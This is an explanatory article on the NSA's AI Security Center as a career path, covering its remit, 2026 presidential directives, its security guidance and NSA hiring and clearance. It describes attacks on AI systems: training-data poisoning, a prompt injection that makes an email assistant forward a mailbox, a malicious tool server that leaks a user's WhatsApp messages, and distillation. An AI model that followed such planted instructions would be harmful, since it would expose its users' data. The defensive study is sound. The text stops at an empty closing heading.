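# The NSA's AI Security Center as a career route into AI security

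## What the center is and what it has been ordered to do

The AI Security Center is a unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that works to protect artificial intelligence systems from attack, theft and damage. It mainly serves the government bodies and companies that build or run AI for American defense and intelligence. General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced it in September 2023. Since October 2026 the agency has called it the Super Intelligence Security Center, because President Donald Trump told the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

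The NSA has two missions. One is foreign signals intelligence, which means intercepting and decoding the communications of other countries' governments, armed forces and agents. The other is cybersecurity, which mainly means keeping foreign hackers out of the networks that the American military and intelligence services depend on. The AI Security Center belongs to the cybersecurity mission. It sits in the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies and has belonged to the agency's Cybersecurity Directorate.

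The center serves National Security Systems and the defense industrial base. National Security Systems are federal information systems used for intelligence, for codes and codebreaking, for commanding military forces, or as part of a weapon, such as the program that steers a missile. The term also covers systems that are critical to a military or intelligence mission or that hold classified information. Routine office software doesn't count, so an army payroll program ordinarily isn't a National Security System. The defense industrial base is the set of companies that supply the US military. These firms own their networks, and the NSA offers them cybersecurity services.

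### The 2023 announcement and the center's remit

Nakasone announced the center on 28 September 2023 at the National Press Club in Washington. Clark (2023) reported in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, for the Defense Department's news service, that it would consolidate the NSA's existing work on AI security, but did not list the units or projects it took over. The center was to become the government's "focal point" for best practices, methods of evaluating AI systems and frameworks for judging their risks. It would work with industry, national laboratories, universities, other agencies and "select foreign partners".

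Nakasone said that adversaries who had stolen American intellectual property for decades would try to "co-opt our advances in AI and corrupt our application of it". The first danger is that they copy a trained model. Its weights (the learned numbers that make it up) fit on a few disks, and whoever copies them has the model. The second is sabotage, in which someone leaves the model in place but tampers with what it does.

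The mission statement on the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page is to promote the secure development, integration and adoption of AI in National Security Systems and the defense industrial base. "Promote" is the right verb for a body that mostly advises. The page lists three tenets:

- finding and countering weaknesses in AI systems that matter to the United States and its allies
- building partnerships with industry and outside experts
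- developing, evaluating and promoting good security practice

The NSA claims to contribute knowledge of the attackers. A company that builds AI models can hire excellent security engineers, but it can't intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages to learn which of the company's systems that service is trying to enter. This is the best argument for having such a center at a spy agency rather than a civilian one. It also means that staff are least free to discuss the most valuable part of their work.

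The NSA still uses Nakasone's 2023 definition of AI security, which is protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing".

An army trains a model to spot vehicles in satellite photographs. An adversary slips doctored pictures into the training data, and the model learns to ignore any truck with a certain pattern painted on its roof.

An AI system does the wrong thing when, for example, an assistant reading an officer's email follows hidden instructions in one message to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address.

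*Revealing the wrong thing.* A model trained on sensitive reports repeats passages from them to a user who has no right to see them.

Trump's memorandum of June 2026 on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives a more formal definition of AI security. It defines the term as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, from design through deployment, across the whole "AI technology stack". These are the three standard goals of computer security. Confidentiality matches Nakasone's "revealing", and integrity covers most of "learning" and "doing". His slogan doesn't cover availability, which means that people can use the system when they need it. The stack also includes chips, servers, cloud services and data center storage, which are not on the NSA's list of training data, models, abilities and lifecycles.

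Both definitions differ somewhat from what AI safety researchers call alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend. The NSA's fuller wording is about "digital attacks, thefts, and damage", so a model that deceives its users with no attacker involved is at best a borderline case, though "doing the wrong thing" could be read to include it. In the memorandum, Trump defines "steerability" (the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives) and "controllability" separately from AI security, and he directs agencies in general, not the center, to prioritize research on them. Someone coming from alignment research should expect a related field that shares some methods but deals with a different threat.

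### The new name

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September 2026. It directs executive departments and agencies to use the terms "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents.

The order's definition of "superintelligence" (SI) covers whatever the US Code already covers under "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The statute describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set, so a spam filter would seem to qualify. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, but when the NSA writes on the center's page that it has "decades-long SI expertise", it means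 expertise in AI.

Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and earlier presidential directives keep their wording, according to Wiley Rein's legal alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). That may change, because Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until the end of November, to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

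For now, anyone looking for information on the center needs both of its names. The June 2026 memorandum uses "AI Security Center". In an October press release, the NSA (2026) used "Super Intelligence Security Center". The release also referred to CAISI, the civilian testing body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, by its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In early December, Giella still found "SI" and "AI" side by side on several departments' websites.

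### A place in an agency that is reorganizing

Where the center will end up inside the NSA is less clear than its web page suggests. General Joshua Rudd, the agency's director, told staff in early September 2026 that five "mission centers" would replace its directorates, according to unnamed sources cited in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026). The five cover China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. A unit for AI security could plausibly go under either the cybersecurity center or the AI one. The cybersecurity center would keep it among defenders, while the AI center might put it beside people whose job is to deploy AI quickly. Matishak could not establish what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which currently houses the AI Security Center.

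Rudd gave the agency 30 days to start. Work was to begin in October, as *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reported, and a former official told Matishak that the new bodies should be fully operational by January. The NSA page, which the agency has edited since the renaming order, still places the center within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. This is weak evidence, because the sentence uses "will be" and reads like text from the center's launch with only an abbreviation changed.

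The page does not list a head of the center either. Matishak's sources said the NSA had picked a chief for the new AI mission center, but that is a different and larger post.

Otto (2026) reported in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* that in October Nakasone, long out of office, called the overhaul "probably needed." He added that its success would depend on execution and on a workforce under growing pressure from retirements. Current and former officials told Matishak that the last restructuring on this scale, about ten years ago, was a failure that left more bureaucratic confusion. The agency abandoned a later plan. Someone who applies to the center in late 2026 may well start under a different chain of command from the one on the web page.

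### Executive Order 14409: testing frontier models

Two presidential directives from June 2026 set most of the publicly known duties that affect the center. Trump signed the first, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reads the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new way to attack computer systems.

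Section 3 covers the most capable models. It sets a 60-day deadline for the Treasury secretary; the secretary of war, acting through the NSA director; and the homeland security secretary, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defense agency.

They must first develop a classified process for benchmarking how good AI models are at cyber operations. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. The order doesn't explain the secrecy, but it may be meant to keep developers from training their models to the test and to avoid showing adversaries which abilities the United States considers dangerous. Officials may share the resulting assessments with developers "as appropriate".

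The officials must also set a threshold on that scale, and a model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, who consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Read strictly, that phrase refers only to setting the threshold. A later clause has developers engage "the Federal Government", without naming an official, to learn whether a particular model meets the designation. The natural reading is that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides whether a particular model meets it, but a lawyer could dispute the second power.

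The next item is a voluntary framework that lets developers do three things. A developer can ask whether a model still under development counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". It can also help the government choose those partners, who get early access so they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

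The 30 days end when a company releases the model to trusted partners, not when it releases it to the public. If a company plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March, and to everybody on 1 May, the government could have the model from about 30 January under the framework. The order sets no interval between release to the trusted partners and release to the public.

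Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. A developer can therefore decline to offer access, and the section sets no penalty for declining. The NSA director has authority over a definition, which is much less than the power to stop a release. That authority could still matter, because a company that released a covered model without offering access would have to explain its decision after an incident.

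Section 3 does not name the center. As the NSA's specialist body for AI security, the center would be the obvious unit to run such tests, but the text equally allows the director to assign them to another part of the agency.

### NSPM-11: partnerships, baselines and test methods

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, or NSPM-11, followed on 5 June. Its main purpose is to get AI into military and intelligence use faster, and in its opening section Trump complains of the "undue bureaucracy" of earlier administrations. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, NSPM-11 rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum 25, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2024. Any duty that rested on the Biden memorandum alone lapsed with it, after less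 than two years. Duties that rest only on NSPM-11 could also lapse under the next president.

Section 4(c) is the only provision in the two directives that names the center. Within 120 days, the secretaries of war and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director, "through the AI Security Center", must develop partnerships with willing companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The provision singles out "malicious distillation attacks". In distillation, someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains a second model on the answers, so the second model gains much of the original's ability without anyone stealing the weights.

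The White House memorandum lists what such partnerships may include:

- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint red-team exercises, in which specialists attack a system in order to find its weaknesses
- help with vetting a company's personnel
- joint security research that companies could not undertake alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centers
- technical support like that which defense suppliers already get

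This widens the range of organizations the center can help. The center's mission statement covers National Security Systems and the defense industrial base, which don't include an AI developer that sells mostly to consumers and businesses. Under 4(c), such a developer could get the kind of help a missile manufacturer gets. However, the center shares the task with three other departments and offices, and the memorandum requires them to coordinate their approaches to companies only "when practicable", so a lab's security team might hear from several of them at once.

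In the same memorandum, Trump sets out a policy that no company should be able to disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. He directs department heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with firms that repeatedly act against this and the memorandum's other policies. The center's prospective partners, the companies with the most advanced models, could therefore lose their contracts. The drafters seem to have seen this problem. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year, and the permitted grounds include "test and evaluation arrangements" and "threat intelligence sharing", which are close to the work the center would want to continue during a dispute.

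Two further provisions assign work to the NSA director without mentioning the center. Section 5(e) requires the director, the secretary of war and the Director of National Intelligence to write a joint strategy for managing AI risk, along with guidance that sets baseline AI security practices for the whole national security enterprise. The NSA director does this as National Manager for National Security Systems, the official responsible for securing those systems across the government. These baselines have more reach than the center's public advice because they are meant for every agency that runs such systems.

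Section 5(f) requires the secretary of war, through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard procedures for testing and evaluating AI systems, verifying that a system meets its specification, and validating that it does the job its users need. White House officials review both products before publication. For these procedures, the memorandum adds "where appropriate" and allows classified versions, so outsiders may never see some of them.

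The table lists the tasks in the two directives that involve the NSA. The due dates follow from the number of days each provision allows.

| Provision | Task | The NSA's part | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409, 2(d) | Clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws | Treasury consults the director | 2 July |
| Order 14409, 3(a) | Classified benchmarks and threshold for covered models | Director, who makes the determination | 1 August |
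| Order 14409, 3(b) | Voluntary framework for access to covered models | Director, with Treasury and CISA | 1 August |
| NSPM-11, 4(b) | Roadmap for computing resources, including an AI test range | Director, in coordination | 3 September |
| NSPM-11, 4(c) | Partnerships to secure companies' advanced AI | Director, through the center | 3 October |
| NSPM-11, 4(f) | Shared exchanges of data and models | Director, as National Manager | 3 October |
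| NSPM-11, 5(e) | Strategy and baseline AI security practices | Director, as National Manager | 3 October |
| NSPM-11, 5(f) | Standard test methods | Director, for the secretary of war | 3 October |

Only one of the eight rows names the center. The center may well do much of the work in the other seven, because the director has good reason to use a specialist AI security unit. But neither directive records a decision to assign it that work, so a candidate who takes a job there to test frontier models, for example, is relying on an internal decision.

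The directives are good evidence of duties and authority but of little else. Trump made both "subject to the availability of appropriations", and neither allots the center any money or posts. They set due dates but don't show whether officials delivered what was due. The list of duties is also incomplete, because section 3(d) of NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex.

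## What the center's published guidance says

The center has led three public documents on securing AI, and the NSA has put its name to several more that other agencies led. Most are cybersecurity information sheets, the NSA's format for nonbinding technical guidance.

### The documents in order

- 27 November 2023, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. The NSA joined this British-led document, which the NSA's *News & Highlights* page describes as help for developers, providers and owners of AI systems.
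- 15 April 2024, the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). The center led it, with six partner agencies. It is for owners of National Security Systems and defense companies that run AI built by someone else.
- 22 May 2025, the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). The center led again, with five partners. The readership is wider and includes civilian federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.
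- 3 December 2025, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The NSA joined CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and others. Operational technology means industrial control systems, so the natural readers are the people who run plants and pipelines.
- 13 March 2026, *AI ML Supply Chain Risks and Mitigations*. Australia led, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists the NSA among seven agencies that backed the expanded version. It is for organizations that develop, deploy or buy AI, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*.
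- 30 April 2026, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The NSA (2026) joined this Australian-led guidance on AI agents, for government, critical infrastructure and industry.
- 20 May 2026, the NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). The center released it without partners, for organizations that connect AI to other software in high-stakes settings.
- September 2026, the NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026). The NSA published this one for military and defense-industry network defenders. It deals with attackers who use AI, which is a neighboring subject to protecting AI.
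- 20 October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The center joined CAISI, CISA and others in offering what the NSA describes as ten practices to help organizations prepare for and handle incidents in which AI agents take significant actions their users didn't intend.

The NSA has also signed shorter warnings, including a June 2026 statement by the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and a joint statement in December on advances in cryptography.

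The NSA does not tag all of the center's work. In July 2026, the center's tag on the NSA's *Press Releases & Statements* page covered only the 2024 and 2025 sheets and a conference notice. The May 2026 sheet was missing, although the NSA (2026) had named the center as its publisher.

In April 2024 the center planned a series on data security, content authenticity, model security, identity management, testing and red teaming, and incident response and recovery, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA offers advice to strengthen AI system security*. The center published the data security sheet 13 months later and the incident guidance 30 months later. The plan didn't include the Model Context Protocol because Anthropic didn't release it until November 2024.

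### The 2024 starting point: running someone else's model

The center and its partners wrote the April 2024 sheet for organizations that get a model from a developer and run it on their own servers or in a private cloud. The sheet does not cover companies whose staff use a chatbot hosted by another firm. Much of the advice is ordinary computer security applied to AI systems.

The work starts with the deployment environment. The agencies tell the organization to require a threat model from the developer, a written account of who might attack the system and how. The person responsible for the organization's cybersecurity should also be responsible for the AI system's. The technical team isolates the model in a hardened container or virtual machine, sets the firewall to allow only approved connections, and encrypts the weights, outputs and logs. It stores the keys in a hardware security module,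 a tamper-resistant device. The agencies assume that intruders will eventually get in, so they also want a way to cut every inbound connection at once in a major incident.

A downloaded model can carry malicious code, since some file formats run instructions when a program opens them. The agencies therefore recommend that staff inspect and scan a new model in a separate secure zone before running it on the main network. They also recommend using digital signatures and checksums to confirm where the file came from and that nobody changed it on the way. Because a signature can't show that the developer's own model is sound, adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail, is a better check of that. The agencies call for thorough testing after any modification, and for an archived copy of each release so the operator can go back to the last good version.

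To protect the weights, the agencies recommend requiring two people to act together for access and having the model's interface return only the data a task needs. Returning full probability scores with every answer helps an attacker more than returning the answer alone. The agencies also recommend storing the weights in a vault, a highly restricted network zone, or a hardware security module. The module is probably unrealistic for a large model, because such devices usually hold keys, not hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Protecting the weights while the model runs is harder, because they normally sit decrypted in memory, where encrypting the stored files doesn't help. In the 2025 data sheet, the agencies went a little further and recommended secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that shield data during processing.

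The last part of the guidance covers operation and maintenance. The agencies want administrators to log in with multifactor authentication from dedicated workstations, and outside experts to try to break in before launch. Logs should cover inputs, outputs and intermediate states, and repetitive queries should trigger an alert because someone may be probing the model automatically. The operator should fully evaluate each new version of the model for accuracy, performance and security before it goes live. The operator also needs backups that nobody can alter and a way to delete old models and keys beyond recovery.

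### What later guidance added

The 2024 sheet mentions prompt injection (hiding instructions in a model's input) only in passing and doesn't cover AI agents that operate other software. The Australian-led documents fill part of this gap. The supply chain guidance extends the checks to training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. In the guidance on agents, the agencies tell organizations to start with low-risk tasks and avoid giving agents broad access, TechInformed reported.

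The center's own contribution is the May 2026 sheet on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting a model to outside tools, such as a database or a code repository. The protocol makes authorization optional and leaves most security to whoever implements it.

The NSA describes an attack that researchers demonstrated on an assistant with access to a user's WhatsApp account. They connected the assistant to a second, malicious tool server. The server gave a harmless description of its tool at installation, then replaced it with a malicious one after the second use. The assistant then exposed the user's messages without notice or approval. The 2024 checks on the model file would not have caught this because nobody had altered the model.

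The center advises operators to place agents, tools, models and users in separate trust zones and to treat every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step. Each tool should run in a sandbox with only the permissions it needs. Messages should carry signatures and expiry times, so that an attacker can't record a valid message and resend it later. Logs should record every call, with its exact parameters and the identities involved. The center also tells security teams to scan their own networks for servers that staff installed without approval. Some of these protections are hard to buy ready-made, and the NSA concedes that security proxies built for the protocol are still immature.

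### Data risks and the measures against them

In the May 2025 sheet, the NSA and its partners sort the data risks into three categories: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift.

Supply chain risk comes from data that outsiders collect. Some large image datasets are lists of web links, and some of the domains behind the links have expired. An attacker can buy those domains and replace the pictures. The agencies call this split-view poisoning and estimate that it often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one dataset. They recommend that the curator publish a cryptographic digest of every original item and that users discard any download that doesn't match.

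Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because it publishes snapshots of its pages on known dates. An attacker can insert a false edit just before a snapshot, and the snapshot preserves it even if editors correct the live page an hour later. The agencies cite an analysis in which attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They recommend that such sites randomize the order in which they copy pages, or freeze edits long enough for someone to review them.

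Data crawled from the open web has no curator and no original version to compare it against. The agencies suggest trusting an item only when many websites carry it. They advise organizations that can't check this to avoid crawled data for now.

The label "maliciously modified data" is slightly off, because three of the five risks under it can arise by accident.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Main measures |
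|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | An attacker plants bad examples, or reconstructs private training data from a model's outputs | Filter out anomalies, secure the training pipeline, combine several models, anonymize sensitive data |
| Bad data statements | The records that describe a dataset are missing or wrong | Check the records before training and fill gaps from trusted references |
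| Statistical bias | Unrepresentative data pushes errors in one direction | Audit the data, sample more widely, keep training and test sets apart |
| Inaccurate information | Someone inserts false material | Check facts, trace sources, remove false items, add more good data |
| Duplicates | Repeated items get too much weight | Find exact and near copies and deal with them |

The agencies say that adding good data helps only when there are few poisoned examples, and that it can't repair a model that has already finished training.

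Data drift can happen without an attacker, when the world changes and the data a deployed model receives stops resembling its training data. The agencies recommend monitoring inputs and outputs, comparing their statistics with those of the training data, and retraining on current data. Their rule of thumb is that slow change more likely means drift and sudden change more likely means an attack. This rule is unreliable because one of their own examples of drift, a data field that switches from miles to kilometers, is sudden, and a patient attacker could poison data slowly.

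### An illustration: 10,000 documents

In this invented example, a contractor collects 10,000 maintenance documents to train a model. As each document arrives, the contractor runs it through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short digest. The common SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit digest, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different one. The contractor signs the list of digests and stores it separately from the documents.

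Later an intruder alters 50 documents. Before training, the contractor computes all 10,000 digests again and finds that 9,950 match and 50 don't. The chance that any of the 50 altered documents would match its old digest by luck is at most about 50 in 2^256, or roughly 4 in 10^76. The contractor can discard the 50 or restore them from backup. This check works only if the intruder can't also rewrite the list of digests, so the agencies pair digests with signatures and an append-only record.

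Now suppose one of the other 9,950 documents gives the wrong torque for a bolt, and the error was already there when the contractor received the document and computed its digest. A matching digest is overwhelming evidence that the document has not changed since then, but it is no evidence that the torque is right. The document will pass every check as long as it stays unchanged. A signature adds only the identity of whoever vouched for the file. The agencies give a similar warning about content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits.

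The contractor needs evidence from outside the file to find the error. Someone can compare the document with the manufacturer's manual before recording it, or check whether independent sources agree. If one supplier's document proves false, provenance records let the contractor find and recheck everything else from that supplier. The contractor can also require suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, though a certificate covers only what the supplier knows. Anomaly detection would probably catch a torque ten times too high but miss one that is 10% off.

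### The skills this work calls for

Judging whether a model has drifted or been poisoned and designing the tests a new version must pass both take machine learning engineering. The advice on trust zones and weight storage is security architecture, and someone who can do the machine learning work but has never designed a network would struggle with it. Threat analysis means working out who could mount an attack and how much it would cost them. The $60 figure matters because it means a hobbyist could afford to poison a dataset.

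Technical writing matters more here than people may expect, because seven agencies in five countries had to agree on the wording of the 2024 sheet, and a contractor's engineer had to be able to act on it. The sheets credit only agencies, so the people who write them don't get a public byline.

The 2024 sheet and the 2026 protocol sheet cite only public works, including research papers, standards and company blogs. The NSA's special knowledge of attackers may have shaped which threats the center chose to cover, but outsiders can't see this in the references. That knowledge is easier to see in the cyber hygiene guide, where the NSA draws on its own defensive operations and says it validated the measures against AI-generated attack plans. A candidate can practice a fair part of the center's public work without access to secrets, for example by writing a threat model for one of the deliberately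 vulnerable protocol servers that researchers have released.

### Uptake and assessment

There is little evidence that anyone follows the guidance. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine briefed clients on the data sheet in *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), which shows attention but not adoption. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) refers readers to the same sheet, but the directorate co-wrote it. There appears to be no public survey or audit of how many contractors follow the advice.

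*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks, including the center's April 2024 sheet, against 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. No framework covered most of the threats in any of the paper's nine categories. This is weak evidence against the sheet, which the center wrote for a different purpose and before such systems were common. The method also has limits, since the researchers used generative AI to draft the threats and describe an initial review by a single certified professional. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists closing gaps in cybersecurity guidance as a policy goal, but its summary doesn't assess the center's sheets.

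Defense contractors will have stronger reasons to follow a different set of rules. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), Congress has told the Pentagon to write an AI security framework and build it into its procurement rules and contractor certification program. The center's staff may well contribute to the framework.

The public guidance gives a good picture of the center's technical subjects and partners but reveals little about its classified work. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) summarizes a December 2025 law that requires the NSA director to write and update guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. The director may issue it in classified or unclassified form. No title on the NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* list for January to July 2026 refers to that law, so the guidance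 may have been late, published under another name, or issued without public release. Even if all the guidance were public, it wouldn't show whether any contractor had changed how it protects a model.

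## How people are hired, cleared and paid

Outsiders can sometimes apply to the center by name. In a job notice for its Mathematics Research Group, the NSA wrote that it was "actively seeking mathematicians with experience in AI security and agentic AI" for the center. The notice also advertises jobs in a research office that works on statistics and machine learning, so a successful applicant could end up in either place. The notice probably dates from the first nine months of 2026, because it uses the center's old name and its pay range is slightly higher than the one in *ARM* (2025), an August 2025 NSA notice for similar work.

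Applicants by this route need a degree in a technical field with at least 24 semester hours of advanced mathematics (roughly eight courses). The lowest level on offer is "senior", which requires six years of relevant experience after a bachelor's degree, four after a master's or two after a doctorate. New graduates, and security engineers without enough mathematics, have to join the NSA through a general notice and hope that the agency places them in the center. The center's page on the NSA website invites partnerships with industry and universities but lists no vacancies.

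### The AI Engineer notice

The most relevant general notice, the NSA's *AI Engineer* (2026), was open for five days, from 9 to 13 February. Anyone waiting for the next round would benefit from having a résumé and transcripts ready. The NSA lists the job as full time and on-site at Fort Meade, Maryland.

According to the NSA, its AI engineers train models, deploy them and watch for falling performance. They adapt language, vision and audio models to the agency's problems and test the results against what its missions need. The stated purpose is to keep the NSA at the front of "intelligence collection, processing, and reporting". This work is mostly building AI for the agency's own use, while the center's job is protecting AI that other people run, though the skills overlap a lot. The NSA offers only placement in an unnamed "mission office" or a training program, depending on which skills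 it needs, so an applicant who wants to do security should ask about placement at the interview.

The table gives the minimum experience for someone with a degree in computer science or engineering. The AI Engineer notice has one pay range for all levels, $87,362 to $197,200. The starting pay for the two middle levels comes from two other NSA notices, *Computer Science Engineering Professionals* and the one for mathematicians, which have the same maximum pay.

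| Level | Years after a bachelor's | Years after a master's | Years after a doctorate | Lowest published salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 0 | 0 | not listed | $87,362 |
| Full performance | 3 | 1 | 0 | $105,262 |
| Senior | 6 | 4 | 2 | $132,751 |
| Expert | 9 | 7 | 5 | not given separately |

Applicants with an associate's degree can also qualify, if they have two years of experience for an entry-level job or eleven for an expert one. At entry level, applicants with a bachelor's degree in artificial intelligence need a year of experience, but those with one in computer science need none. Applicants for expert jobs must also have led an AI project team or owned a model.

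Applicants have to pass the Data Science Examination, a test of statistics, mathematics and computer science taken at a local testing site. The NSA also uses the exam to hire data scientists. Its notice for those jobs has the same pay range and treats AI engineering as part of data science, so it offers another way to apply for much the same work.

Notices like these are reliable on requirements and pay. They don't give the number of applicants or offers, so readers can't calculate an acceptance rate from them. Their lists of duties are written for the whole agency, which makes them a poor guide to a week's work in one small unit.

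### Ways in

Student programs and permanent jobs are open only to US citizens, according to the NSA's *Apply Your Expertise To The Mission*. Students also go through the security and psychological screening, so someone who wants a summer placement should apply many months ahead. The NSA helps run the National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity, which accredits college cybersecurity programs. An agency representative told WorkingNation that the NSA recognizes graduates of these programs when they apply, which presumably gives them a modest advantage.

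The best-known federal scholarship in the field, CyberCorps Scholarship for Service, pays for a degree. The graduate must then work for the government for as long as the scholarship lasted, either at the NSA or at another agency.

The NSA may put a new graduate hired as an AI engineer into its three-year Data Science Development Program. Participants take courses and do rotations of some months each in several offices. The rotations could be a way into the AI Security Center, though the NSA doesn't promise one there.

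Tahira Mammen became acting chief of the newly created center in December 2023, 18 years after joining the NSA. According to INSA's *Tahira Mammen*, a biography from an intelligence trade association, Mammen entered in 2005 through an older program of this kind, the Cryptologic Mathematician Development Program. Mammen then spent more than a decade in computer network operations, first as an analyst and then leading innovation projects, and later became cybersecurity director at NSA Texas. Mammen has bachelor's degrees in Russian linguistics and mathematics and a master's in statistics.

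**Mid-career hires** enter at the senior or expert level. Under the notice that names the center, they serve a two-year trial period, or one year if they are veterans with hiring preference. The job then ends automatically unless the NSA certifies in writing that keeping the employee "advances the public interest". The criteria include the agency's needs as well as the employee's performance, so a good employee could lose the job during a reorganization for reasons unrelated to their work.

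People also leave the NSA and come back. In January, the NSA (2026) announced Tim Kosiba as its deputy director, the agency's second-highest job. Nextgov/FCW's *NSA alum returns to agency to serve as deputy director* (2026) reports that he began his career at the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, moved to the FBI in 1996 and joined the NSA in 2007. He later ran the agency's computer network operations before leaving.

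These two biographies show that a mathematician and a former investigator could both rise at the NSA. The sample is badly skewed, because agencies publish biographies of people who reached the top, not of those who left early. The biographies also contain nothing about whether either person enjoyed the work.

**Military service.** Some NSA staff are uniformed military personnel. A first enlistment commits a recruit for up to eight years, usually including some time in the reserves. The armed forces choose the posting, so enlisting is a poor way to aim for one small unit, though a veteran who leaves with a clearance has an advantage later.

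**Contractors.** Companies supply staff who work alongside NSA employees. Booz Allen, a large contractor, has advertised for an "AI Model SME" (subject matter expert) at Fort Meade. *NSA to host a hacker reunion in bid to rebuild secretive unit* (Matishak, 2026) quotes a former official on the "blue/green split" between government staff and contractors, named after the colors of their badges. Some projects are open only to government staff, who have blue badges. A contractor with an active clearance can move to the government side much faster than a newcomer.

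AI developers may offer another route into this work. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic in which cleared specialists help evaluate and harden commercial frontier models.

Two other employers do unclassified or partly unclassified work on the same problems. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) has a post called *AI Security Researcher*. Its staff study the robustness of AI systems for the Pentagon and present findings at academic conferences. CAISI, the civilian testing center, has recruited for a team working on AI agent security. It used direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip some of the usual competitive hiring steps when candidates are scarce.

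### From application to first day

After the exam, the NSA interviews candidates, usually by phone or video. It may ask them to record answers to a list of questions instead of speaking to an interviewer, according to *Application Process* on the intelligence agencies' careers site. The hiring manager then decides whether to make a conditional job offer. A recruiter checks the details in the application and calculates a salary from the candidate's education and experience.

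The offer is conditional on a security clearance, which is the slow part of hiring. The candidate fills in the SF-86, a long federal questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators check the answers against records and interview people who know the candidate. The candidate also takes a polygraph test, in which an examiner asks questions while a machine records signs of stress, and goes through psychological screening. The offer becomes firm only if officials then grant the clearance.

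The NSA says the whole process takes six months to a year on average, depending on the job and the candidate. ClearanceJobs' *NSA Pre Employment Processing and Application Timelines* (2023) reproduces one applicant's diary. The applicant interviewed in November 2022, then received a conditional offer and completed the questionnaire in February 2023. A request for more information about the questionnaire came in July, and by August, nine months after the interview, the applicant had only reached the background investigation. This is one person's experience from three years ago, but it fits the official range and suggests which stages take longest.

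Other agencies also have clearance queues. CISA's acting head told DiMolfetta (2026) that about 250 prospective hires were awaiting clearance in September (*CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

Candidates cause some of the delay by leaving gaps in the questionnaire or answering follow-up questions late. Drug use is a common reason for refusal. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, warns in its *Application Process* that recent or frequent use may disqualify a candidate, including marijuana use in states where it is legal. The NSA tests its staff for drugs at random and probably has a similar policy. Under the government's common standards for clearances, officials also weigh unpaid debts, close foreign ties and dishonesty, and lying on the form often hurts a candidate more than what the lie was meant to hide.

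### Two invented applicants

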